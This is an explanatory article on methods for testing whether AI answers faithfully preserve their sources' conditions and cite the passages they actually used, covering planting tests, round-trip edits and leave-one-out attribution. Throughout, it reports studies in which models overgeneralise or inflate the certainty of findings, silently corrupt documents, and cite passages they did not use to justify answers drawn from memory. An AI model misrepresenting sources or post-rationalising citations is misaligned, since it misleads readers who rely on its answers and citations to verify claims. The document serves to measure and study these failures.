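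A paraphrase is legitimate, and so is a valid deduction that answers the question. For example, "no" would be a good answer to someone who asked whether the trial had lasted six months, even though the word appears nowhere in the report. An added assumption is acceptable if the reader shares it, though ideally the answer would include it. Induction can also be reasonable, but it goes beyond the report, and the answer should make that clear.

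The list of conditions is still needed alongside the taxonomy. The trimmed answer is a valid deduction, and "the drug reduced relapse" could be a word-for-word quotation. Both are legitimate steps from the source, but they omit too much of it. Sarkar and colleagues also don't specify which steps are permissible, because this varies between, for example, legal and medical work.

### Questions for someone who has seen only the answer

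Another way to find omissions is to write questions from the source and give them to a person who has only the AI's answer. For the drug report, the questions might be how old the patients were, how long the trial lasted and how many trials there were. Someone with the full answer can respond to all three, while someone with the trimmed answer should report that the first two details are missing.

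The questions must come from the source, because nobody writing them from the answer would ask about an age limit that it had dropped.

This design can also detect a misleading impression. Suppose people are asked whether the drug has been shown to work in a 70-year-old. Those who read "The drug reduces relapse" may well say yes, while those who read the full answer, which includes the age limit, should say no. Comparing lists of conditions would reveal the missing age limit but not whether its absence misled anyone.

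People can guess, so the tester needs a second group who answer the same questions without any text. Suppose this group gets a share $b$ right and the group with the AI's answers gets a share $a$ right. If people who can't find the information guess as well as the group without any text, the share of cases in which the answer conveyed it is

$$\frac{a-b}{1-b}.$$

For example, if 70% of people would guess correctly that a drug trial lasted less than six months, and 85% get it right after reading the AI's answers, those answers conveyed the information in half of the cases, not 85%. A judge model can replace the readers, but its training data may include a famous trial, in which case it could appear to find conditions that the answer left out.

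### Blind identification of the version

The tester can also make two versions of the report that differ only in a qualifier, one with "adults under 65" and the other with "adults over 65". The model receives one version, chosen at random, and answers a question about the drug. A reader who doesn't know which version the model received then sees the answer beside both and has to pick the one it came from.

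If a share $q$ of the answers carry the qualifier, readers will identify all of those correctly. For the rest they can only guess, and they will be right half the time. The share of correct choices is therefore

$$p = q + \frac{1-q}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = 2p - 1.$$

If readers choose correctly 57% of the time, only 14% of the answers carried the qualifier. Treating 57% as the share of faithful answers would overstate that share fourfold.

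The doubling also applies to the margin of error. With 100 answers, a result of 57% has a 95% interval of about 47% to 67%, so the share carrying the qualifier could be from zero to about a third. Estimating that share to within five percentage points takes about 1,500 answers.

The formula assumes that no answer states the wrong qualifier. If a share $w$ of answers do, because the model changed "under" to "over", their readers will always choose wrongly and $2p-1$ will equal $q-w$. A result of 57% could then mean that 24% of the answers stated the age limit correctly and 10% reversed it. Letting readers reply "can't tell" helps to distinguish answers that reversed the limit from those that omitted it.

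Testing a hedge works slightly differently. Suppose one version has "may reduce relapse" and the other has "reduces relapse". A reader who sees "The drug reduces relapse" will choose the second version rather than guess. If half the answers come from each version, readers will correctly identify the source of every answer from the plain version, and of the share $q$ of answers from the hedged version that keep the "may". Their average accuracy is $(1+q)/2$, so the same formula holds, provided the model never adds a "may" to answers from the plain version.

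This design tests whether the answer depends on the source, as well as whether it preserves what the source says. A model that answered from memory would write "under 65" whichever version it had, so readers would be right half the time and the score would be zero. The other designs in this section can test dependence only if the tester also edits the source.

No published study seems to have used exactly this design. The nearest relative is probably a method from Darrin, Arous and colleagues (2024), in *GLIMPSE*, for summarising the peer reviews of a scientific paper so that a reader can tell which review each summary came from. A language model plays the reader. It computes how probable a summary $s$ would be given each review $d$, and converts this into a probability that $d$ was the source:

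$$L(d \mid s) = \frac{P(s \mid d)}{\sum_{d'} P(s \mid d')}.$$

"The paper is well-written" fits any review that praises the writing, while a sentence recommending acceptance may fit only one. Because reviews of the same paper differ in dozens of ways, a summary can identify its source even if it drops every qualifier. Darrin and colleagues also used the probabilities to choose good summaries, not to measure what a model had preserved.

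### Converting a document and back

A round-trip test asks a model to transform a document and then, in a new session, to reverse the change. If nothing was lost, the result should match the original, so nobody has to write a reference answer. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) applied this test to real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. In one case, a model had to split a charity's accounts into files by type of expense, then merge them back into one file in date order.

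Each field has its own scoring program. The one for recipes gives 40% of the score to the ingredients, 40% to the steps and 20% to the tips. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, but changing it to 0.2 kg doesn't affect it. General measures of similarity, including a GPT-5.4 judge, explained at most a quarter of the variation in these scores.

After one round trip, the three best of the 19 models scored between 94% and 97%. After ten round trips, or twenty edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 81%, Claude Opus 4.6 73% and GPT-5.4 72%, while the average across all the models was about 50%. Newer models probably do better, because the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 15% to 72% in the 16 months leading up to GPT-5.4.

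About 80% of the damage came from occasional round trips that each lowered the score by at least ten points, rather than from gradual loss. Gemini had no such failure in 62% of its runs, so someone who spot-checked a few documents could easily conclude that the system was safe. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly altered it, which is harder to notice because the document still has the right number of entries.

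A model that left the document untouched would get a perfect score, so Laban and colleagues checked that the models had attempted the edits. Since the documents came from the web, a model might also have restored a lost detail that it knew from training. Someone testing the drug report could ask for a table of results and then for a report written from the table, but should first change "12-week" to an invented value.

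Round-trip tests work only for reversible changes, such as turning a report into a table and back. They don't work for summaries, because a good summary leaves out information on purpose. They can therefore show whether a system handles a source carefully, but they can't directly test a short answer.

### Overgeneralised summaries of research

The largest test of scope in summaries is Peters and Chin-Yee's study in *Royal Society Open Science*. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Of these, 4,300 were based on 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and 600 on full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it made a generic claim, used the present tense or recommended an action, and compared each summary with its original.

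Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many summaries of the 100 abstracts contained one, first with a simple request for a summary and then with an added instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | With the accuracy instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
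| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

With the 20 originals subtracted, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, which is the study's main result. The Claude models never exceeded 20%. The accuracy instruction increased overgeneralisation in every model in the table except Claude. The cause is unknown, though Peters and Chin-Yee cautiously suggest that the instruction might work like telling a person not to think of a pink elephant.

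To see whether people also overgeneralise, the study used 100 medical articles that NEJM Journal Watch, a digest by experts for other experts, had already summarised. The human summaries weren't significantly more general than the articles. The odds that a model's summary contained a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times the odds for a human one, with a 95% interval of 3.06 to 7.70. The difference in how often they generalised is smaller than that ratio suggests. If 40% of the human summaries had generalised, for example, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the models at 76%, which is less than twice as many. The comparison is still good evidence against blaming overgeneralisation on the need to be brief, since the experts were summarising too. Press officers and journalists might have done worse.

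The measure is based on grammar, so it can't show how many important conditions were lost. DeepSeek's summary of a study of weight-loss surgery changed "was associated" to "is associated" but kept "in adults with obesity", and it counted as an overgeneralisation. The trimmed answer about the drug would probably pass because it is in the past tense.

In a more serious case, an abstract concluded that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. It left out the dose, the 26 weeks and the placebo, and added a claim about safety that wasn't in the abstract's conclusion.

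Models may generalise because training rewards confident, widely applicable answers. Peters and colleagues raise another possibility, that models rate generics as more credible than people do. In their survey, ChatGPT-5 preferred generics for reporting science, while the human respondents clearly disfavoured them.

### Certainty in newer models

Peters and Chin-Yee tested their most recent models in March 2025. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested later models, but measured changes in certainty rather than scope. The models rewrote 397 single-sentence findings from scientific papers as newspaper reports and paraphrased 800 sentences from radiology reports. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then judged whether each original or its rewrite expressed more certainty, with the two labelled "Text A" and "Text B" to hide which was the original. It judged every pair twice,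 with the order reversed the second time, and contradictory verdicts counted as a tie.

In the news task, GPT-5.4 changed the certainty in 46% of its rewrites, Claude Opus 4.7 in 56% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 70%. Claude and Gemini mostly raised it, while GPT-5.4 lowered it about twice as often as it raised it. By the same measure, journalists' versions of these findings differed in certainty from the originals 24% of the time, but the journalists weren't working from the same instructions. On the radiology sentences, the three models changed certainty in 19% to 27% of cases.

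People find such judgements difficult. When 129 people compared a sample of the pairs, their agreement was only about 0.25, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The judge model matched the average human verdict better than a typical individual did, so it was a reasonable substitute for human judges, but any single verdict is weak evidence.

Repeated paraphrasing can make the problem worse. After Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased the radiology sentences once, 20% expressed more certainty than the originals, and after five rounds 40% did. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round.

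Belem and colleagues also tried to prevent the changes. Setting the models to always choose the most probable word increased distortion, whereas Peters and Chin-Yee had found less overgeneralisation at the equivalent setting, so the setting does not reliably fix both problems. Telling the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the degree of certainty worked better, lowering the average distortion in the news task from 64% to 42%.

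After the instruction about certainty, the models increased and decreased certainty about equally often. A tester who measured only the average change would have found almost none, even though the models still changed the certainty of about two in five sentences.

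## Tests of whether the cited passage was the one used

An answer can keep every condition in its source and still cite the wrong passage. A system with five retrieved passages might take a fact from one and cite another, or it might draw the fact from its training and cite whichever passage looks suitable. Editing all five passages together shows whether the answer depends on them as a group, but a citation usually points to one. A citation is faithful only if that passage both supports the statement and helped to cause it.

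### Moving a citation with four words

The *planting test* checks a single citation by adding words to a passage that the model did not cite. Khan and Bhuyan give a clear example. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, five passages and the question "Who plays Joker in Batman: The Dark Knight?" One passage came from an article about the actor Heath Ledger and mentioned the role. Another was a plot summary of an episode of a Batman cartoon. The test had three steps:

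1. The model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker, and it cited the Ledger article.
2. The researchers copied four words from this answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", and pasted them onto the end of the cartoon summary.
3. They asked the question again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary.

The Ledger article was still among the passages and still supported the answer, while the cartoon summary had gained only an unfinished sentence. If the model chose citations based on the meaning of the passages, its citation should not have changed. The model may well have taken Ledger's name from the Ledger article in the first run, but a citation that four stray words can change is poor evidence that it did.

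Wallat and colleagues introduced the test in December 2024. They reasoned that adding irrelevant material shouldn't change a faithful citation if the answer stays the same. They tested Command R+, a large model that Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations, on Natural Questions, a collection of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia. They planted short phrases such as "Emperor penguin" in three kinds of document. Command R+ cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was chosen at random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. They concluded that post-rationalisation is common.

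### The run without planted words

These percentages don't show how often the model would have cited the documents anyway. In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan added a control, which is the same run without the planted words. The *attributable rate* is the difference between the two:

$$\text{attributable rate} = P(\text{cites the passage} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{cites the passage} \mid \text{no words planted}).$$

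They also planted words in three kinds of passage. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Natural Questions. In the first two rows, a case counts only if the model cites the altered passage for the sentence the words came from. In the last row, a case counts if the model cites that passage anywhere in the answer.

| Where the researchers planted the words | Cited with planted words | Cited without them | Difference (points) |
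|---|---|---|---|
| A retrieved passage that the answer did not cite | 52 of 371 (14.0%) | 0 of 371 | +14.0 |
| A passage from a different question | 40 of 371 (10.8%) | 0 of 371 | +10.8 |
| A passage that the answer cited for another sentence | 58 of 69 (84.1%) | 69 of 69 | −15.9 |

The last row shows the selection effect described earlier. The model was already citing these passages, so the control rate is 100%, and the raw rates of 79% to 90% across four datasets are not evidence by themselves that planted words attract citations. Planting the words lowered the rate by 10 to 21 points. When the researchers counted only citations for the right sentence, the control rate fell to nearly zero and the rate attributable to the planted words was 11% to 20%. Planted words therefore do attract citations to passages the model already cites.

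The control in the first row had to come out at zero. Removing the added words restores the original input, and the researchers had set the model to always choose the most probable next word, so it repeated its first answer. This control can't show what adding *any* four words would have done. That seems to matter, because in the last row 11 of the 69 passages lost their citations after the researchers had only added words to them. The additions must have disturbed some answers in ways that had nothing to do with attracting a citation. A better control would add four unrelated words to the same passage.

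Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, included a control of this kind in a related test on legal reasoning. They asked models whether the facts of a case violated a named article of the European Convention on Human Rights, then swapped that article for another. The verdict changed in 31% to 59% of cases, depending on the model. Rewording the question alone changed it in 14% to 23%, so some of the changes after the swap were probably due to general instability.

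The middle row of the table comes closest to the better control because both of its runs contain the same out-of-place passage, with and without the planted words, and so involve much the same disturbance. Without the words, the models cited that passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases. This variant also avoids a problem with uncited passages, some of which may already support the answer. For 37% of the Natural Questions items, all five passages came from a single document, and moving a citation from one part of an article to another may do little harm. The attributable rates with out-of-place passages were lower, at 2.1% to 10.8% depending on the dataset, but they are arguably the safer estimate of the planted words' effect.

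### Does training for correct answers help?

Khan and Bhuyan ran the test mainly to see whether a popular kind of training makes citations more faithful. They compared the base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it. A search agent runs its own searches before answering. The developers of all three had a program check each final answer against a reference and used the result as a reward in training. R-Search's developers also rewarded steps in its search.

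The researchers put about 500 questions from each of four datasets to every model. Three of the datasets draw on Wikipedia, and the fourth, RAGTruth, uses web pages. All four models received the same five passages and instructions, which required exactly one citation per sentence. The table shows attributable rates, in per cent, for words planted in uncited passages.

| Dataset | Base model (95% interval) | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
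|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 (10.4 to 17.8) | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 (6.2 to 12.0) | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 (11.8 to 18.2) | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 (1.8 to 3.9) | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

None of the agents showed a detectable improvement over the base model. Search-R1 and ReSearch were slightly better in some cases and slightly worse in others, and these differences could all be due to chance. R-Search was worse on all four datasets, but only the 3.0-point difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant. That difference wasn't significant when the researchers used out-of-place passages or counted citations anywhere in the answer, so the evidence that R-Search's training did harm is weak.

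The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about seven points. Seven points is half the base model's rate on Natural Questions and more than twice its rate on RAGTruth, so an improvement of that size was impossible on RAGTruth. The intervals around the individual differences are more informative. In 11 of the 12 comparisons, they rule out a halving of the base model's rate, though only narrowly for Search-R1 on Natural Questions. Smaller improvements remain possible.

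We would expect this result, since none of the rewards depended on which passage an agent cited. But the test also took the agents out of their usual setting, where they choose their own searches, and gave them five fixed passages in an unfamiliar format. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30% for the base model, and the questions it skipped may have been the ones where citing was hardest. The study also lacked a model trained on the same data without rewards, so it can't separate the effect of the rewards from that of further training in general.

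Khan and Bhuyan suggest making the planting test part of the reward, with a penalty whenever a citation follows the planted words. That might work, but a model could learn to ignore unfinished sentences at the ends of passages, where the researchers always put the words, and keep matching words everywhere else.

The paper describes roughly one in seven of the base model's citations on the Wikipedia datasets as unfaithful. The pooled rate across the three datasets is 13%, closer to one in eight, but the word "unfaithful" is a bigger problem. The test measures how many citations change when four words are planted in the passages. A citation that changes may have been faithful before the planting, as the first citation of the Ledger article may have been. And a model that answers from memory might cite the passage most similar to its answer, and still cite it after four words are added to another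 passage. The share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful could therefore be higher or lower than 13%.

### Why 57% and 14% are not comparable

Both studies planted words in uncited documents for questions from Natural Questions, and their rates were 57% for Command R+ and 14% for Qwen. The studies also differed in how they chose the documents, what they planted and what they counted, so the rates are not evidence that citations became four times as faithful between 2024 and 2026, or that Command R+ is four times as bad as Qwen.

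Command R+ first predicts which documents are relevant and which it should cite. For the 57% variant, Wallat and colleagues used documents that it had rated relevant but left uncited, so a small change could easily have been enough to get them cited. Khan and Bhuyan used any uncited passage among the five, including ones that may have been useless to the model.

Command R+ can also cite several documents for one statement, so it could add the altered document while keeping its original citation, and this would count towards the 57%. The Qwen models had to give exactly one citation per sentence, so they could switch to the altered passage only by dropping the one they had cited before.

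The 2024 study also excluded reruns in which the original statement didn't reappear, which were 30% to 37% of the total. For random documents, the 12% rate is 116 of the remaining 936 cases, and it would be 9% if all 1,344 cases were counted. The filter is meant to ensure that the model is citing the document for the same statement, but the statement's reappearance isn't evidence that the planted words had any effect. When Khan and Bhuyan planted nothing, the four words they would have planted still appeared in 60% to 74% of answers, because they came from the model's original answer.

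The two studies' figures for out-of-place documents are much closer, at 12% and 10.8%, but this may be a coincidence because the studies differ in so many other ways.

### Obedience or unfaithfulness?

Khan and Bhuyan concede that the planting results have a more charitable interpretation. They told the model to answer using only the passages. Once the planted words are in the cartoon summary, the summary does contain part of the answer, so a model that cites it could be following instructions rather than being unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan suggest checking a sample of cases by hand to see how often each interpretation applies, but they haven't done so.

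Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) argue in *Citation Failure* that a model should cite a relevant document even if the answer came from what the model learned in training, because citations exist to let readers verify answers. Strong models do this well in simple cases. GPT-5.2 cited the right document for 99.5% of questions when only one of 20 documents contained the answer. When an answer required facts from two to four paragraphs, it cited 80% of the paragraphs needed.

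The Heath Ledger citation fares badly even by this standard, because a reader who followed it would find only a plot summary and an unfinished sentence. Other cases may be more defensible. If the planted words were "released the film in 1977" and the passage was already about that film and its studio, the altered passage might properly support the answer, and a model limited to one citation could reasonably choose it. Obedience explains why a model *may* cite the altered passage, but not why it would cite an unfinished sentence instead of an article that supports the whole answer.

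The planted words may also have changed how the model arrived at its answer. If it read "Heath Ledger plays the" at the end of the cartoon summary and took the name from there, then citing the summary accurately reported what it did. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes this doesn't happen.

Checking by hand would show how often the altered passage supports the answer, but not which passage the model used. As long as both passages give the same name, the answer is the same either way. A better test would give them different names. Suppose a tester changes "Heath Ledger" to "Colin Marsh" in the Ledger article, removes Ledger's name from the other passages and plants "Peter Vane plays the" in the cartoon summary. There are four informative results:

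- The model answers "Colin Marsh" and cites the article. The citation is faithful.
- The model answers "Colin Marsh" and cites the cartoon summary. The citation is unfaithful, and obedience is no excuse, because the summary names somebody else.
- The model answers "Peter Vane" and cites the cartoon summary. The model used the planted words, so the citation is faithful, however silly the answer.
- The model answers "Heath Ledger" and cites either passage. The name came from memory, and the model attached the citation afterwards.

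A less famous role would work better, because models tend to reject edits that contradict well-known facts. Neither planting study ran a test like this.

Abbas and colleagues tested for answers from memory by putting the same false value into every passage. In one case, the passages gave 1866 as the date when the Seljuk Empire began. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the correct date, 1037, and cited two of the passages. It can't have taken the date from them, because none of the passages still contained 1037. All 35 of the answers that this model gave from memory had a citation, as did 96% of those it took from the passages. For the four larger models in the study, between 89% and 100% of answers from memory had a citation. So post-rationalisation, in which a model cites a passage it didn't use, does occur, and the presence of a citation is almost no help in judging whether an answer came from memory.

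Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered from memory more often when the false date was further from the true one. The share of answers from memory was 4.6% when the date was two to five years off, 8.2% when it was 18 to 40 years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. A model that rejects a wildly wrong date may still have relied on the passage when the date was right, so the lowest figure is probably the best guide to ordinary use. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers changed the text of the passages but overlooked the titles, so a model could still read the true date in a title like "2016 Summer Olympics". This inflated the rate for this model from 8.2% to 18.7%.

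Abbas and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on QAMPARI, as did Khan and Bhuyan. The model answered from memory in 3 of 124 cases (2.4%), while planted words changed its citations in 29 of 319 (9.1%). The first sample is small and covers only answers containing numbers, but if the gap is real, most of the citations that changed belonged to answers that did come from the passages. In those cases, the model would have used its documents properly but chosen its citations unreliably. This is less worrying than an answer from memory for a reader who wants to know whether the answer reflects its sources, but it can be just as bad for one who wants to check the answer by following the link.

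### Looking inside the model

Van Dort and Heuss found something similar when they studied what leads Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another small open model, to add a citation. They gave it each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, and measured whether this made the model more likely to start a citation or to end the sentence.

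In both runs, the model was asked for the capital of Uganda, and the relevant document read "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." The model's internal state at the word "Uganda" in the question differed between the runs, apparently because it reflected whether the same name had appeared in the document. Copying this state from one run to the other was enough to restore or remove the citation. The state at the answer word, "Kampala", had less influence. If the model cited the document because it had found the answer there, we would expect the state at the answer word to have more influence.

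They could also change the citations with little effect on the answers. Strengthening the components involved by a factor of 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly changed how many answers were correct. Weakening them removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations and slightly reduced accuracy.

This supports the idea that matching names and words drives citations, and that the model may choose its citations largely separately from its answers. But in this experiment the question matched the document, whereas in the planting test the answer does. The experiment also used a different model and gave it only one document at a time. The researchers didn't trace how that model produced its answers, so the separation is a plausible hypothesis that they haven't tested directly.

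### Changes that should not matter

A test that adds no words avoids the question of obedience. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, had a search agent based on GPT-5.4 answer 129 everyday questions and saved its searches and the pages they returned. For 113 questions, they picked two documents from the same search that supported the same fact. They could then alter one document, leave everything else unchanged and have the model write its final answer again.

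In one comparison, researchers turned each sentence of a document into a list item, changing only the line breaks and list markers. The share of answers that cited the document rose by 6.7 percentage points (95% interval 1.1 to 12.4). If this is right, formatting that adds no information can affect whether a document is cited.

However, the researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance. In the 30 groups of related questions they chose to repeat, the effect was −1.7 points at first and −8.3 when they ran them again. The layout may matter in some cases, but the experiment doesn't establish that lists attract citations.

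The researchers also repeated runs without changing anything, and in 18 of 120 cases (15%) the model cited the document in one run but not the other. A planting test on a commercial system should therefore include unchanged reruns, to show how many citations appear and disappear by chance.

Other work has mostly found that formatting has no effect. Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026), in *What Gets Cited*, ran 252,000 trials with six models, giving the model two sources that differed in one respect each time. Formatting had no consistent effect on which source the model cited first, but the order of the sources had a very large effect in all six models. The researchers work for Sprinklr, a marketing-software company whose customers want to be cited, but this gives them no obvious reason to favour either result.

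Selvam and Ghosh found much weaker effects of order. In the original searches, the agent cited 85% of the documents listed first and 43% of those listed fifth. But moving a document above its competitor raised its chance of being cited by only 7.9 percentage points, and made no difference in a separate set of 56 pairs. Most of the gap in the original searches is therefore probably due to search engines putting better pages first. The two studies' results may differ partly because of the number of citations in each answer. In the trials with two sources, 86% of answers contained a single link, so the model had to choose, and it is reasonable to choose the first of two equally good sources. The search agent's answers typically had 29 citations, which left room for both documents.

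Even a reliable effect of layout or order wouldn't prove that the citations were unfaithful. The model writes a new answer after each change, and it might draw more on a document that is easier to read or comes first. Citing that document more often would then be accurate. Here, too, the tester would need to give the two documents different values for the same fact and check whether the value in the answer matches the cited document.

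## Measuring how much each source influenced the answer

Editing a passage or planting a phrase tests one fact or citation at a time. If a system has retrieved ten documents, a tester may want to score how much each one affected the answer. The usual method is to remove a document and measure how much less probable the same answer becomes.

### Leaving out one document

*Leave-one-out* measurement starts from an answer that the model has already written. The tester gives the model the same question and documents, minus one, and has it calculate how probable the original answer would now be. The model writes nothing new. For an answer $y$ with $|y|$ tokens, a question $q$ and a set of documents $C$, the influence of document $d$ is

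$$a(d) = \frac{1}{|y|}\Big[\log p(y \mid q, C) - \log p(y \mid q, C \setminus \{d\})\Big].$$

Suppose a model has the drug report and an article about drug prices, and answers "It lasted 12 weeks", which we treat as four tokens. With both documents, this answer has a probability of 0.60. Without the report, the probability drops to 0.03, so the report's score is $\ln(0.60/0.03)/4$, or 0.75. Without the price article, the probability is 0.57, so the article's score is 0.01.

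A score can also be negative if removing a document makes the answer more probable, as might happen with a second trial that found no effect on relapse. Some versions of the method set negative scores to zero, which hides the documents that count against an answer.

Scoring ten documents takes eleven calculations, but they are quick because the model only has to process existing text. The tester needs the model's probabilities, and Abbas and colleagues note that the leading commercial models don't provide the ones required.

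Averaging over tokens can hide a large drop in the one token that matters. In the example, nearly all of the drop comes from the token "12". If the answer had twelve tokens instead of four, the same drop would give a score of 0.25. Abbas and colleagues compared probabilities with and without all the retrieved passages, and found that looking only at the disputed number identified answers that came from memory better than averaging over the sentence did.

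Holding the answer fixed can also hide a source's influence on later sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The second sentence follows from the first, which is still there when the model calculates the second one's probability. Removing the document with the birth date may therefore barely change that probability, although the age ultimately came from that document.

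### Does it find the right documents?

In *The Laws of Context Allocation* (August 2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues tested leave-one-out on questions with several correct answers. They gave a model two documents, each containing a different correct answer, along with distractors that contained none. They compared leave-one-out with two measures of how similar a document is to the question. BM25 counts shared words, giving rare ones more weight, and cosine similarity compares numerical representations of the two texts.

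They reported the results as AUC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen document with an answer above a randomly chosen distractor, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With 24 documents and distractors on unrelated topics, BM25 and cosine similarity both had an AUC near 1.0, compared with 0.829 for leave-one-out. With three documents and distractors on the same topic as the question, BM25 fell to 0.444 and cosine similarity to 0.484, both about chance, while leave-one-out had an AUC of 0.876. With 24 documents and same-topic distractors, leave-one-out still had an AUC of 0.824.

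Distractors on the same topic are closer to real use, because a search engine picks documents similar to the question. But the similarity measures were weak baselines here because they ignore the answer. Searching the documents for the answer's words would probably have worked well, since only two of the documents contained an answer.

The labels are also less certain than they look, because Liu and colleagues knew which documents contained an answer but not which ones the model had used. The model may have been able to answer some questions without the documents. The test is therefore good evidence that leave-one-out doesn't score a document highly just because it is on topic, but weaker evidence that the scores measure the model's use of each document.

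Liu and colleagues also measured false positives. They set a threshold that about 5% of unrelated distractors would exceed, then applied it to passages on the same topic that didn't contain an answer. Up to 37% of these passages exceeded the threshold when the model wrote its own answer for each set of documents, but the rate stayed close to 5% when the researchers held the answer text fixed across the sets.

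The 37% is only an apparent false-positive rate, because a passage without the answer can still affect what a model writes. If the passage prompts the model to add a caveat, for example, a high score is correct. Models also write longer, more hedged answers when they have more documents, which changes the average per token.

The number of documents affects the scores even when the answer is fixed. In the most controlled measurements, doubling the number of documents lowered the share that counted as used by about 38%. A threshold chosen for five documents may therefore be too strict for twenty. Removing a document also shifts the position of the text after it, but this seems to have little effect, because replacing the document with neutral text of the same length gave similar results.

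### Facts that appear more than once

The main weakness of leave-one-out is that it can miss the influence of redundant sources. Suppose a system retrieves two copies of the drug report. The answer has a probability of 0.60 with one or both copies and 0.03 with neither. Removing either copy alone leaves the probability at 0.60, so both score zero even though the answer depends on the report.

This kind of repetition is common in long documents. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, searched for copies of the facts needed to answer questions about reports, papers and slides. For 19.5% of the questions in their main sample, a necessary fact also appeared outside the place the benchmark listed. Two human reviewers found copies that the original search had missed, so the true share may be about a third. Copies were most common in financial reports, where they turned up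 for 14 of 26 questions.

The researchers then covered parts of the pages and asked the questions again. The table shows the percentage of each model's originally correct answers that stayed correct.

| Model | Repeated facts tested | One location covered | All known locations covered | Facts found in only one place, that place covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% | 16% |
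| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% | 33% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76% | 20% | 11% |

("One location" means the location listed in the benchmark, which occasionally had more than one part.)

Between 41% and 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when Yuan and colleagues covered only the listed location, but not when they covered every location they had found. A tester who covered only the listed location could have concluded that these answers didn't depend on the document. The samples are small and were chosen so that a copy was always present, so the percentages don't apply to documents in general. GPT-6.1 Sol's high figures are partly due to facts that remained visible in places the researchers had missed.

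One remedy is to remove every copy together. Yuan and colleagues had a model look for the copies, and covering the ones it found produced 78% of the effect of covering all the known ones. But the model found only about half of the pages with copies. Even a perfect search wouldn't show which copy the model read when answering. Identifying that copy requires giving the copies different values, as in the Heath Ledger example.

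### Random removals

ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes many parts of the context at once. It works in four steps:

1. It splits the context into parts, usually sentences.
2. It removes a random selection, with each sentence having a one-in-two chance of staying.
3. It calculates the probability of the original statement with the sentences that remain, and repeats this with new random selections.
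4. It fits a formula that predicts the probability from the sentences present.

If $v_i$ is 1 when sentence $i$ is present and 0 when it isn't, the formula is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i,$$

where $p$ is the probability of the statement and the weight $w_i$ is the influence score of sentence $i$. The fitting method, called LASSO, pushes most weights to zero, on the assumption that only a few sentences matter. This makes the method cheap. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 random removals were enough, whereas leave-one-out would have needed 98.

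Random removals help with redundancy because both copies of a fact are sometimes missing together. In the example with two copies of the drug report, the left side of the formula is 0.41 when at least one copy is present and −3.48 when neither is, a difference of 3.88 before rounding. Adding a copy raises the value by that amount only when the other copy is missing, which is half the time. Each copy therefore gets a weight of about 1.94 instead of zero (ignoring the small reduction from LASSO).

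Each copy gets less credit as the number of copies grows. If $m$ copies contain the fact and any one of them is enough, each gets a weight of $3.88/2^{m-1}$. With five copies, each gets 0.24, and together they get less than a third of what a single copy would get alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues warn that their formula may fail when many sources contain the same information. They suggest checking its predictions against removals that weren't used to fit it.

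Yuan and colleagues found that ContextCite splits credit among copies of a passage. When a copy was present, the passage listed in the benchmark got about a third of the score that listed passages got without copies. All the copies together got about as much as one passage without copies.

Random removals did no better than leave-one-out in Liu and colleagues' test with interchangeable documents. The two documents that leave-one-out ranked highest covered 79% of the answers, compared with 75% for ContextCite, which uses random removals, and 65% for a random ranking. A method got credit for finding any document with the right answer, so it didn't matter how it divided the score between copies.

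### Facts the model already knows

A low score can also mean that the model learned the fact in training. If the drug trial is famous, "12 weeks" may remain probable after the tester removes the report, as it might in a no-source run. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ContextCite can therefore give a low score to a passage that supports the answer.

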